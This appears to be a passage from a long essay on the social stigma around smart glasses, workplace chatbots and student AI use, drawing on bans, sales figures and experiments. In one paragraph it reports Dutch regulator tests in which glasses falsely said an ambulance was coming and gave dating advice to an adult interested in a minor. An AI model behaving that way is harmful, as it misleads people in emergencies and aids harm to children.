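Private venues were quick to ban smart glasses. Hutchinson's round-up for August 2026 includes British pubs and restaurants that banned Meta's glasses to protect the privacy of customers and staff, and theatres and cinema chains that did the same. The hacker conference DEF CON also banned them, citing the risk of unauthorised recording.

Some bans have little to do with public disapproval. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement told its staff not to wear the glasses because they count as personal body-worn cameras, which its rules ban from federal workplaces. The Week cites Pero's explanation that the agency doesn't want incidental information going back to Meta. Courts were wary of cameras long before smart glasses. Philadelphia's courts have banned all smart glasses and threatened violators with arrest, according to a compendium on the subject by the G7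 data protection authorities (G7 DPAs, 2026). In Los Angeles, a judge scolded members of Mark Zuckerberg's team for wearing Ray-Ban Metas into a courtroom, Ticong reports in *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*.

Governments moved more slowly. As of 6 August no country had banned the glasses outright, though a few barred them in certain settings, according to TechRadar's *Could Meta Ray-Bans be banned in Europe?*. That month the German non-profit HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta and other manufacturers, seeking to stop the sale of glasses that can record. On 5 October Norway's government announced that it would propose a temporary ban in places such as parks, beaches, schools, museums and health facilities, but gave no date for the bill. On 13 October the EDPB recommended noticeable lights or sounds during recording, blurring of bystanders,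 and limits on continuous recording and livestreaming. Australia's government has proposed restrictions in federal workplaces, according to EconoTimes.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, went further on 19 November and advised people not to buy AI smart glasses. It had studied six models on sale in the Netherlands and tested two extensively. *Dutch Privacy Watchdog Tells Consumers Not to Buy AI Smart Glasses* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results. During a simulated resuscitation, one pair repeatedly told the wearer that an ambulance was on its way when nobody had called one. Another gave dating advice to an adult who had expressed interest in a minor. Some models also let strangers nearby connect to them.

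The Dutch data protection authority can fine companies for misusing personal data, but only product safety regulators can ban the glasses, according to InternetUA's *Регулятор у Нідерландах закликав не купувати розумні окуляри з ШІ* (2026). The authority's advice combines a reason to disapprove of other people's glasses, secret filming, with a reason not to want a pair oneself, an imaginary ambulance. A fall in Dutch sales wouldn't show which message worked.

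Meta's new range in June 2026 had no camera cover and no announced defence against tampering with the recording light, which disappointed Pero. By early August, according to MediaPost, Meta was issuing moderation bans on its platforms, updating the hardware safeguards and trying to curb the harassment trends. In late September it introduced a camera-free pair of Ray-Bans at about 450 Singapore dollars. That pair removes the real objection for someone who mainly wants music and an assistant, but it may not remove the suspicion, because a stranger who can barely spot a camera in a frame will also have trouble telling that there isn't one.

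### Did demand fall?

Demand for the glasses kept growing through the backlash, but much more slowly by the third quarter of 2026. EssilorLuxottica's sales of AI glasses doubled in the first half of the year, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Essilux*. The research firm Omdia estimated worldwide shipments of AI glasses in that period at 4.2 million, up 127% on a year earlier, with Meta accounting for 3.4 million. In the third quarter, EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables rose from €402 million to €486 million, an increase of only 20% at constant exchange rates, according to its *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026). Wearables include Nuance Audio hearing devices, so growth for AI glasses alone could have been higher or lower.

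The timing fits a backlash that peaked in July and August. Investors had long worried about privacy and sales of the glasses. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story, reported that the company's share price had nearly halved in a year before it jumped 14% on the sales results.

There are more ordinary explanations, however, starting with the comparison with the year before. Omdia's figures imply that all makers together shipped about 1.85 million pairs in the first half of 2025. If Ray-Ban Metas sold 7 million that year, at least 5 million of them sold in the second half. Shipments and sales aren't exactly comparable, but the third quarter of 2026 was clearly being measured against a much stronger period than the first two quarters were. Some buyers may also have been waiting for newer glasses. ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica et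 Meta dégainent de nouveaux modèles de lunettes connectées* (2026) reported the launch of new models on 23 September, a week before the quarter ended, and Google planned to release its own glasses by the end of the year. Others may have bought the glasses that Meta began selling without the Ray-Ban name in June.

The regional pattern also gives little support to the view that the backlash slowed growth. ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica ralentit moins que prévu au 3e trimestre* (2026) reports that wearables revenue in North America grew by a high single-digit percentage, despite what the company called an increasingly demanding comparison base. If growth was 20% overall, it must have been above 20% in the rest of the world combined, which includes Europe, where regulators, pubs and campaigners had been most active. Strong growth in Asia could be masking weakness in Europe, but the published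 figures show no sign of a European boycott.

### People who stopped wearing them

Sales figures miss owners who have stopped wearing their glasses. Some owners seem to have done so. *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (Bell, 2026) reported in July that online criticism was affecting owners' habits, and the Economist's correspondent is an example. Such a change costs the manufacturer little, because these owners have already paid for their glasses.

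Owners can also compromise by wearing the glasses on a country walk and leaving them at home when they go to the gym. People did the same with voice assistants, which they came to use in the kitchen rather than on the bus. A ban in a pub or at a conference encourages this compromise because it applies only to that place.

People who never bought a pair are harder to study. Someone who liked the idea of sunglasses with speakers, then heard the phrase "pervert glasses" and bought headphones, doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Growth of 20% doesn't show how many such people there are, because nobody knows what growth would have been without the label. Meta's logs would be the best evidence on both groups. They could show how many pairs are switched on each day and whether use fell in July among people who bought theirs before the label spread. Neither price nor waiting for a new model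 would explain a fall among those owners.

### Blind and visually impaired wearers

Some people need the camera. Since late 2024 the Ray-Ban Meta glasses have worked with Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind people by live video to sighted volunteers. A wearer can ask for help aloud, and a volunteer sees the camera's view. Meta's assistant can also read out a menu or describe a street. A phone can do much of this, but the user has to hold and aim it, often with a white cane or a guide dog's harness in the other hand.

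Google Glass also showed promise as an aid for visually impaired people. Researchers studied its use on public transport, and the Dutch company Envision later adapted the edition Google sold to businesses so that it could read text aloud to blind people. In 2023 Google discontinued that edition, which Envision's product depended on.

Blind wearers benefit greatly from the glasses, so most will probably keep them on and put up with the disapproval. The stigma then hurts them without reducing the number of cameras. They may also have trouble telling that people are staring, or that someone has gone quiet after noticing the glasses. The camera-free model wouldn't meet their needs, because they bought the glasses for the camera.

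The proposed safeguards could also make the glasses less useful to blind wearers. Limits on livestreaming would affect video calls to volunteers. Software that blurs bystanders might stop a wearer from finding out whether a friend has come into the café. Norway's list of places includes health facilities, where a patient may well need help reading a form.

Exemptions would solve part of this. British pubs and theatres already have a legal duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, which may require them to relax a blanket ban. But to claim an exemption, customers without a white cane would have to explain their eyesight to a doorman. Many people with partial sight don't carry one, so they would have to disclose a disability to avoid being suspected of voyeurism.

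### "Social learning" and why the norm may last

Meta expects the objections to fade. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told reporters in June 2026 that he remembered the controversy over camera phones, and that "there is this social learning thing that has to happen". He added that the glasses were popular and that Meta tries to make the people around a wearer comfortable too. Pero read this as telling the public that the problem was theirs.

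Bosworth has a point about phones, since people did object to camera phones and hardly anyone now minds a phone on a café table. But the rules and the phones changed too. Gyms and swimming pools restricted phones in changing rooms, phones sold in Japan and South Korea came with a shutter sound that owners couldn't easily turn off, and in 2019 England and Wales made "upskirting", taking pictures under someone's clothes, a specific offence. Bystanders could also often tell when they were being filmed, because a person filming with a phone usually has to hold it up. Smart glasses remove that cue because the camera points wherever the wearer looks, so what people learned about phones doesn't transfer very well to them.

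The sociologist James Coleman's work gives a more general reason to doubt that familiarity will be enough. He argued in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) that people come to want a norm when someone's action affects others who can't easily bargain with that person over it. A woman on a beach can't negotiate with a man whose camera she hasn't noticed. Getting used to the glasses doesn't help her, since her chance of ending up in a stranger's video rises with every pair sold. The sanction may therefore never shrink, and if so, the toy model has no tipping point.

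People can want a norm without enforcing it, as Coleman also stressed. A bystander who confronts a wearer risks a scene, while everyone else shares the benefit. A house rule in a pub avoids this problem because the staff do the confronting. A rude name helps too, because it is easy to use and helps people know what to look for. Hutchinson also mentions apps that alert users when a device with a camera is nearby. All three make it harder for smart glasses to pass as ordinary frames.

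Smart glasses are also conspicuous because they sit where other people look during a conversation. Devices worn on the body are visible all day, which made the Friend pendant, an AI companion on a necklace, easy to ridicule. A phone owner who senses unease can put the phone in a pocket, but someone whose smart glasses have prescription lenses has to take them off and stop seeing clearly.

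## Chatbots at work: lower ratings, hidden use and pressure to adopt

Office workers can control who knows about their AI use far better than someone wearing a camera on her face can, because a report rarely shows whether a chatbot drafted it. They risk disapproval mainly when they admit to using AI, someone finds out, or their employer records it. Researchers have run more than twenty experiments on how workers' reputations change in those cases and what workers do to protect them. Some employers now require staff to use AI, so a worker may lose standing with a colleague for using a chatbot or with a boss for not using one.

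### Lower ratings for the same work

Jessica Reif, then a doctoral student at Duke University, began this research after employees at several organisations told her why they hesitated to use generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code. They had no complaint about its output but worried about how using it would look. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested whether this worry was justified in four online experiments with more than 4,400 participants. Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

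In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, easier to replace, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell others which tool they had used.

To test whether observers judge people this way, the researchers gave 1,215 participants short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from no one. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups. The comparison with a colleague's help is more informative because those employees hadn't worked alone either. The researchers varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions, and the lower ratings didn't depend on any of these.

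In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers knew that their own pay would depend on the chosen candidate's performance. Those who didn't use AI tended to choose the non-users, while those who used it often were more likely to choose the daily users.

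In the last experiment, 1,006 people rated candidates for a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used tools like Microsoft Office. Participants who didn't use AI saw the AI users as lazier and rated them a worse fit for the job, especially when the task was manual. For the digital task, the penalty disappeared and AI users were rated slightly higher.

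That last result is a reason to be cautious about the other three, because most office chatbot use is more like the emails than the handwritten notes. Reif also told Dolan that her evaluators had never met the people they rated, and that the penalty may be weaker for a colleague with a long reputation for hard work. First impressions matter much more in hiring than among longtime colleagues.

However, reviewers can rate people lower for using AI even when they see the finished work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, showed 1,026 engineers the same snippet of Python code and varied only whether its supposed author had used AI. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average.

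Atlassian found a larger penalty for an ordinary office email. Between 30 March and 7 April 2026, it asked 961 full-time US knowledge workers to evaluate an email summarising a business proposal. Everyone read the same email from the same hypothetical colleague, with a short note on how the colleague had done the work. When the note mentioned AI, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project and thought the colleague was less principled.

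Atlassian's claim that participants rated AI users as ten times lazier is hard to interpret, because a ratio that large can come from a very small base, for example if 2% of evaluators called the silent colleague lazy and 20% said so of the AI user. The 24-point gap is more informative. Atlassian also sells workplace software, including AI products, so it has a commercial interest in its proposed remedy, that companies should celebrate AI use.

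The reason a colleague gave for using AI made some difference to how evaluators judged them. When the colleague said AI had saved time, 45% of evaluators rated the effort highly and 43% would recommend the colleague. When the colleague said AI had helped support the team and the client, the figures were 56% and 51%. Colleagues who gave either reason still did clearly worse than one who hadn't mentioned AI.

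Studies differ on whether women face a heavier penalty for using AI. Acar and colleagues report that women and older workers do. According to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), their experiment varied the supposed use of AI and the engineer's gender, so the evidence is firmer for women than for older workers. In a comparison of identical CVs covered by Fortune (2026), reviewers were twice as likely to doubt the competence of the female candidate, "Emily", when they learned of AI use. One reviewer excused "James" because he "just needed a bit of help putting it together". But gender made no difference in Reif's 384 descriptions, and in a study of 1,030 people reading fictitious advertisements for family doctors, the penalty varied little with the doctor's demographics. The penalty may be heavier for women mainly in fields such as programming, where reviewers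 already doubt them, but none of these studies tested that directly.

In the study of doctors, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it. Some of the gap may be credit for abstaining rather than a penalty for using AI. Most doctors' advertisements don't say whether they use AI, and the study's comparison can't show how participants would rate those doctors against ones who say they do.

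### Inference or punishment

Part of the penalty may be a reasonable inference. If two people hand in the same email and one of them used a chatbot, that person probably put in less effort, and the email is weaker evidence of how well they write alone. An evaluator can conclude this without disapproving of AI. In that case the lower rating is a judgement about skill, and the penalty would shrink if AI use became so common that it no longer distinguished one worker from another.

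Other findings are harder to explain as inference about skill. Atlassian's participants treated writing an email with a chatbot as evidence of weak principles, though it isn't obviously that. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that coworkers are less inclined to help an employee who works with AI, because they see that person as dependent on it. Withholding help is a sanction in the full sense, because the AI user loses assistance as well as coworkers' good opinion.

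Disapproval is also stronger for tasks where effort is a sign of care. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. This held even when they finished the message themselves and were open about using AI. Using AI to write code or organise a schedule drew far less criticism. Colleagues may therefore not object when a manager builds a spreadsheet with AI, but object a good deal when a chatbot writes the manager's farewell note to someone retiring.

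### Trust after disclosure and after exposure

Disclosing AI use doesn't restore trust and may reduce it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who didn't. The disclosers included professors, supervisors and investment funds, and the work included messages, data analysis and art. The effect persisted when the disclosure was reworded or made compulsory. It was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

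People lost more trust when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), the researchers' own summary, therefore suggests that being upfront may be the better policy. As in the toy model, that depends on the chance of exposure, *p*. If a worker loses an amount of trust *d* by disclosing and a larger amount *e* by being exposed, hiding is better for her reputation whenever *p* is below *d*/*e*. For example, if she would lose twice as much trust by being exposed, hiding is better when *p* is below one half.

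The chance of exposure is probably well below that for a short email the sender has edited, but it is higher for a long report with invented references. Compulsory disclosure doesn't change the calculation much unless the employer can catch people who break the rule, which is why the researchers mention enforcing it with AI detectors.

A follow-up paper gives some idea of which parts of the penalty could fade. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann analysed people's written answers about AI use and found three recurring concerns: it isn't how people normally do the work, it suggests a lack of commitment, and the result isn't authentically the person's own. In an experiment and a replication, disclosing AI use strengthened all three concerns, and trust fell as a result. The first concern should weaken as AI use becomes normal, but the other two may not, because a machine-drafted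 appraisal can still seem careless even when everyone sends them.

The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with AI removes the penalty. Duke's Fuqua School of Business reports in *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, its own summary of the experiments by Reif and colleagues, that the bias disappears when evaluators use AI frequently. But 94% of the US knowledge workers in a separate Atlassian survey of 1,006 people had used AI at work in the previous month, so most evaluators in Atlassian's experiment were probably users too, and they still marked AI users down. In the study of family doctors, the penalty was stronger among younger participants, who might seem most likely to be comfortable with the technology.

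Workplace opinion may matter more than personal experience. Atlassian found that in companies that celebrated AI use, the laziness penalty almost disappeared, and evaluators rated AI users as more efficient than colleagues who didn't disclose any AI use. But Atlassian asked people to describe their own team's norms rather than assigning them to companies, so evaluators at pro-AI companies may have thought well of AI users before they joined.

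### What workers do when an evaluator can see

A penalty only checks adoption if workers respond to it by using AI less. The study by Acar and colleagues offers a first clue that they do. Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2025) describes a large technology company where only 41% of 28,698 engineers had tried an AI coding assistant a year after its introduction. The share was 31% among women and 39% among engineers aged 40 or over. According to HR Reporter's *Competence penalty*, the researchers think fear of looking less competent keeps people away from AI even when they have access and training.

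The pattern fits that explanation only loosely. Older engineers adopted the assistant at a rate barely below the company average, so fear of a heavier penalty can't explain much of their reluctance. Among the engineers who did adopt it, Dataconomy reports that women sent a median of 222 prompts and men 327, but the difference was very small relative to the variation within each group (an effect size of 0.03). Different projects or a poor tool could also produce these numbers.

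David Almog, an economist at Northwestern University, excluded such explanations in an experiment with real workers, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026), by varying only what an evaluator could see. In July 2025 he hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, under the company name BuildingAI. They all lived in the United States and had experience of data annotation or similar work. He paid each of them $10 to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After each answer they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time.

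The freelancers also competed for a second job at double the pay. Almog told them that 30% would get it, based on scores from a human resources (HR) specialist he had hired on the same platform. One group learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's. Everyone knew that the specialist had instructions to score people only on their expected accuracy in another round of the same AI-assisted task. Fixing the number of second jobs in advance made it less likely that workers would avoid the AI for fear that it would replace them.

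| Outcome | Switching hidden from the HR specialist | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| The same, counting only images where worker and AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers that were correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's own 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

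Workers whose switching was visible took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but the difference in quality wasn't statistically significant. They also didn't get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog simulated the private group rejecting a random 14% of the AI suggestions they had taken. Their gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3. The effect of visibility was steady over the 50 images and similar across gender, ethnicity, education and experience.

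The model behind the experiment shows why a worker might knowingly accept a worse result. Suppose she thinks her own answer has probability *p* of being right and the AI's has probability *κ*. If the evaluator sees only accuracy, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever *p* is no higher than *κ*. If the evaluator also marks her down for switching, she should switch only when *p* is no higher than *κ* − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty for one more switch, measured in correct answers. When *p* lies between *κ* − *λ* and *κ*, she keeps her own answer even though she believes the AI's is more likely to be right.

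Almog tried to calm these fears by telling about half the workers whose switching was visible that the specialist had already heard about their careful pre-screening and solid record on Upwork. They relied on the AI no more than the workers who hadn't received this message. Some later said that the praise had raised the specialist's expectations, so they had used less AI to try to meet them.

The fear was realistic. Almog invited some of the freelancers back, and 93 of them scored the profiles of 20 other returning workers, seeing only each person's accuracy and reliance on AI. They earned more if the person they were paired with did well, so they had a reason to care only about accuracy. One extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and one extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Taking three more answers from the AI therefore lowered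 a worker's score slightly more than making one mistake. Most of the 93 showed this pattern individually, and only one significantly rewarded reliance.

In the model, if the AI is right 85% of the time and *λ* is 0.36, the penalty is strong enough that a worker should overrule the AI whenever she is more than 49% sure of her own answer. The true cut-off would be even lower, because the AI is less accurate on images where it disagrees with the worker. The evaluators may have been judging skill, since someone who reached 80% accuracy with little help probably recognised more of the images unaided. But they were predicting performance on a task where the AI would be available again, and the workers they marked down had used it as the job allowed.

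The effect also appeared in an earlier online experiment where the comparison of AI use couldn't affect pay. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) gave 220 people the same kind of task, followed by a video call of a minute or two to tell them whether they had won a bonus. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. They used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. They were also 55% more likely to say that the call made them uncomfortable. The effect was stronger among participants from ethnic minorities, but this difference did not reappear on Upwork.

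### What image sorting can show about chatbots

Almog chose a task with AI recommendations partly because people have worked with such systems for longer than with chatbots, so their habits and norms are more settled. Researchers can also easily count how often a worker follows the advice. The experiment is strong evidence that some people will do worse work to avoid looking dependent on AI. Chatbots at work differ from these systems in several ways that affect how far the finding applies to them.

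All the freelancers saw the AI's answer for every image, so the experiment measures how much they relied on it, not whether they would have chosen to consult it. They relied on it only about a seventh less when the evaluator could see. The evaluator also received an exact count of their switches, which an employer reading a chatbot-assisted report usually lacks unless the company logs employees' prompts. A worker who dislikes the logging can use a personal account on her own phone, which the freelancers couldn't do. For chatbots, then, visibility may lead more people to hide their use than to reduce it.

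There is also some doubt about whether the workers feared looking dependent on AI or merely indecisive. The specialist saw how often they changed their minds after advice, which might look just as weak if the advice came from a colleague. Almog didn't include a group that received human advice. His test of what workers feared raises the same doubt. At the end of the job, they chose one of three compliments for their public feedback: hard-working, skilled, or confident in their own judgement. Confidence was chosen by 11.9% of the private group and 25.8% of those who expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used AI more than average. That second group had also read a reminder that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers, which may have prompted the fear. About 30% of them later asked him to leave out the information about AI, so the other 70% were apparently willing to let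 future employers see it.

### Hiding AI use from colleagues

The easiest way to avoid a penalty for using a chatbot is not to mention it. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in jobs ranging from law to marketing in the winter of 2024–25 for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*. All of them used generative AI at least once a week, and none worked for an organisation that explicitly banned it, but several still hid their use. A trainee solicitor said older colleagues looked down on AI and that it was best "not to agitate them". A cybersecurity engineer thought everyone at her company used it, but nobody admitted it while the rules were still in draft.

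The paper's title comes from a university lecturer who applied the guidelines for spotting AI in students' essays to his own writing, removing words such as "delves" and "underscores". Xia and colleagues cite research that found a marked fall in the use of "delve" once people knew it as a sign of AI. That looks like large-scale concealment, although newer models may also use the word less.

Xia and colleagues distinguish concealment from what they call critique, which is removing the signs of AI because the text isn't good enough. The two can produce identical documents. Many participants took pride in the editing because correcting the chatbot showed their superior knowledge of their field. Co-author Advait Sarkar has argued elsewhere that knowledge workers shame AI users to protect their own status.

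Others kept quiet because they thought nobody would be interested. A software engineer said his colleagues cared only that he got the job done. A professor of digital business compared AI to Google or Excel, which she wouldn't discuss over coffee either. A survey that asks people whether they tell colleagues about their AI use will group her with the trainee solicitor, who kept quiet to avoid a sanction.

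This may help explain why surveys of secrecy give different results. In Atlassian's spring 2026 survey, nearly 80% of knowledge workers said they were entirely open about AI with their managers and peers, yet 37% in its earlier research preferred to keep their use of AI quiet. A person can prefer privacy and still answer truthfully when a manager asks. Respondents may also exaggerate their openness, just as students under-report how much they use AI.

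People who are proud of their AI-assisted work don't always disclose the AI's role either. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people in August 2026 to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own work and one that didn't. Their willingness to disclose depended more on the norms around them than on how proud they were. Some would tell colleagues but not clients. Others feared that a simple label would hide their own contribution, and preferred to explain exactly what the AI had done. Only 52 people completed the survey. They were mostly heavy users recruited through the researchers' networks, so even people who use AI a lot are sometimes reluctant to disclose it.

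Hiding AI use does the employee little harm but can hurt the employer. Xia and colleagues interviewed a social media manager and HR assistant who solved a coworker's Excel problem by asking a chatbot and didn't mention it. "She thought I was a genius," he said, and he liked the idea that colleagues would keep coming to him. The coworker never learned that she could have asked the chatbot herself, and the firm now has the wrong idea of who understands Excel, so it may not know what it has lost if he leaves.

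Hidden use also leads people to misjudge how much their colleagues use AI. A data analyst assumed that only junior staff like him used it, and was surprised to learn that his boss did too. A marketing coordinator didn't know that other teams used it until seeing their screens. Xia and colleagues also cite a 2025 McKinsey analysis in which senior executives significantly underestimated how much their employees used AI. The toy model of hidden use predicts this kind of pluralistic ignorance. Managers who don't know about a practice also can't write sensible rules for it or trace its errors.

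### Employers that demand AI use

Some employers now fault workers for not using AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff he expected them all to use AI routinely and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Before hiring, teams had to show why AI couldn't do the work. That August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who, without a good reason, had not started using AI coding tools by his deadline.

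These statements come from the heads of technology firms and don't show how common such demands are elsewhere. They do establish a counter-norm in favor of AI use in those firms, with dismissal as the sanction. Molly Sands, who leads the research team at Atlassian, describes a milder version. In her part of the technology industry, she says, if you don't use AI at all, you're the one "who has to explain yourself", but most workplaces aren't like that.

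*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) covers a wider range of workplaces, using Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. Over that period, the share who used AI frequently (at least several times a week) rose from under 10% to over 27%. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after allowing for demographic differences. In the latest data, only 26% strongly agreed that their employer had communicated such a strategy, up from 15% in 2024.

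A clear strategy may lead people to use AI, but frequent users are also more likely to notice that their employer has one. Makridis argues that employees infer the strategy more from their managers' daily behaviour than from formal announcements. If so, a manager who uses a chatbot in front of the team may do more to convey the strategy than a memo. The percentage of frequent users was in the low 40s among senior leaders and the low 20s among staff without managerial duties. In the hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues, evaluators who used AI frequently were the most likely to favour candidates who used it. These results suggest that bosses may be more lenient than their staff expect, as the data analyst found.

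In the same hiring experiment, the counter-norm hurts people who refuse AI, because a manager who prefers daily users turns down the candidate who never uses it. Competition with colleagues creates a more lasting pressure. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate student workers at a US research university between May and September 2025. All but one used large language models (the technology behind chatbots), although many thought the tools were harming their writing and skills. Viana and colleagues conclude that the students kept using the tools because they would otherwise fall behind colleagues who used them. They describe a cycle in which users notice a risk, such as an invented fact or a peer's disapproval, take steps to reduce it, and find a reason to carry on.

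An employer's demand to use AI doesn't cancel colleagues' disapproval, because the two come from different people. In the toy model, the demand adds a penalty *m* to abstaining, so abstaining is worth −*m* instead of 0. Suppose an employee would gain 0.5 from using AI and lose 1 by hiding it. Without the demand she abstains, because hidden use is worth −0.5. If abstaining carries a penalty of 1, she starts using AI, but she still hides it as long as her colleagues would sneer. Her employer sees use rise on a dashboard, while her team sees no change. Atlassian's findings of near-universal use and a steep penalty for mentioning it are consistent with this.

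Pressure to adopt AI also leads people to hide their failures with it. One lecturer in the survey by Wei and colleagues had tried something with AI that failed, and wouldn't tell colleagues who "are in love with AI". When people hide failures like this, their employer hears about the successes and repeats the mistakes.

Almog's model implies that rewarding AI use lowers accuracy, just as penalizing it does. If evaluators give credit for each AI answer a worker accepts, *λ* becomes negative and the cut-off rises above *κ*, so the worker switches to the AI even when she thinks her own answer is more likely to be right. An employer that counts prompts in performance reviews may therefore get more AI use and worse work. Almog suggests, among other measures, making individual choices less visible, which would weaken both the fear of looking dependent on AI and the temptation to use it for show.

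## Students: shame, secrecy and false beliefs about classmates

A student can still fail a course for using AI, even though some employers now fault staff for not using it. Rules often differ between courses, so a student may have one professor who encourages ChatGPT and another who treats it as misconduct. Classmates also have opinions about AI use. In several studies, students' estimates of how much their classmates use AI often differed from how much students reported using it themselves.

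### The 30-point gap

Surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) suspected social desirability bias, since most surveys ask people directly whether they use AI. They anonymously surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates in the winter of 2024–25. About 60% said they used AI themselves, and about 90% said their peers did.

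Psychologists use indirect questioning to study behaviour that people may not want to admit. The researcher asks each person about their own behaviour, then asks the same question about people like them. Saying that a friend uses ChatGPT reveals nothing about the speaker, so the second answer should be franker. Respondents and the peers they describe belong to the same student body, so if everyone were honest and well informed, the two answers would average about the same. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says he would expect the opposite gap in an office where the boss promotes AI, with workers reporting more use for themselves than for their peers, because those who avoid AI would exaggerate their own use.

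The gap could arise because students hide their own use, overestimate other people's, or both. Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops when he walks to the back of his classroom. But students see the same screens, and ChatGPT on a few of them can give the impression that everyone uses it when only a minority do.

The researchers then described the gap to 98 undergraduates in a separate online survey and asked why it existed. The students mostly pointed to shame, saying that admitting to AI use was like admitting that you were lazy or couldn't do the coursework alone. One thought students feared expulsion, and another that a small group of heavy users had led everyone else to assume that most students relied on AI. So students find the shame explanation believable, but they were guessing about other people, and such guesses may have been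 wrong in the first survey.

The survey's wording may also have produced part of the gap. As The Hechinger Report describes it, the 90% are students who believed that the average student on campus used AI. If exactly 60% of students used it, a well-informed student would say that the average student does, because most do. Everyone could then answer both questions correctly, and the survey would still show 60% for oneself and 100% for others. The researchers also asked how many days a week people used AI, which largely avoids this problem, and a gap remained. The median answer for other students was four to five days, while the most common answer for oneself was zero to one.

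### Checking what students admit

Computer logs are the most direct check on under-reporting. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI and gave each student in that group a ChatGPT account, whose logs they could compare with the students' later reports. Access to AI raised use by 66 percentage points in the logs and by 61 in the students' reports.

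Students were less forthcoming about what they had used it for. In the logs, 56% of the group asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and 46% reported doing so. For drafting text, the logged and reported rates were 29% and 17%, and for editing they were 23% and 14%. The reported rate was therefore about four-fifths of the logged rate for explanations but only about three-fifths for drafting. Some of the mismatch may come from errors by the language model that sorted the logs, or from students who didn't think a quick request counted. Students were free to use AI in this experiment, so they had less to hide than in a course that bans it.

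Outside a laboratory, researchers need people to share their chat logs, and those with the most to hide may refuse. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compares chat histories that volunteers donated with the volunteers' descriptions of how they used AI. The volunteers underestimated how often they asked it to make decisions for them and overestimated how often they used it to think a question through.

A list experiment can reach people who would never share their logs. The researcher gives half the respondents a list of harmless activities and asks only how many they have done. The other half get the same list with one sensitive activity added. Nobody reveals which items apply to them, but the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who have done the sensitive activity. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used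 this method with Vietnamese undergraduates. When asked directly, 9.6% said they had cheated with ChatGPT, but the list experiment estimated 23.7%. Newton, at Swansea University, used a modified version and estimated that 22% of the British students he surveyed had cheated with AI in 2023/24.

Those experiments measured cheating, but the Chicago researchers asked about any use, which many courses allow. A list experiment on ordinary use at Chicago would show whether the true rate was closer to 60% or 90%. *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students* (Bazer, 2025) registered a plan for two such experiments with 600 education students at the University of the Philippines.

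The table lists these checks alongside surveys that asked students to estimate their peers' use. The Middlebury and Dartmouth figures come from *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025), which reports its own survey of Middlebury students and cites a Dartmouth study by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon.

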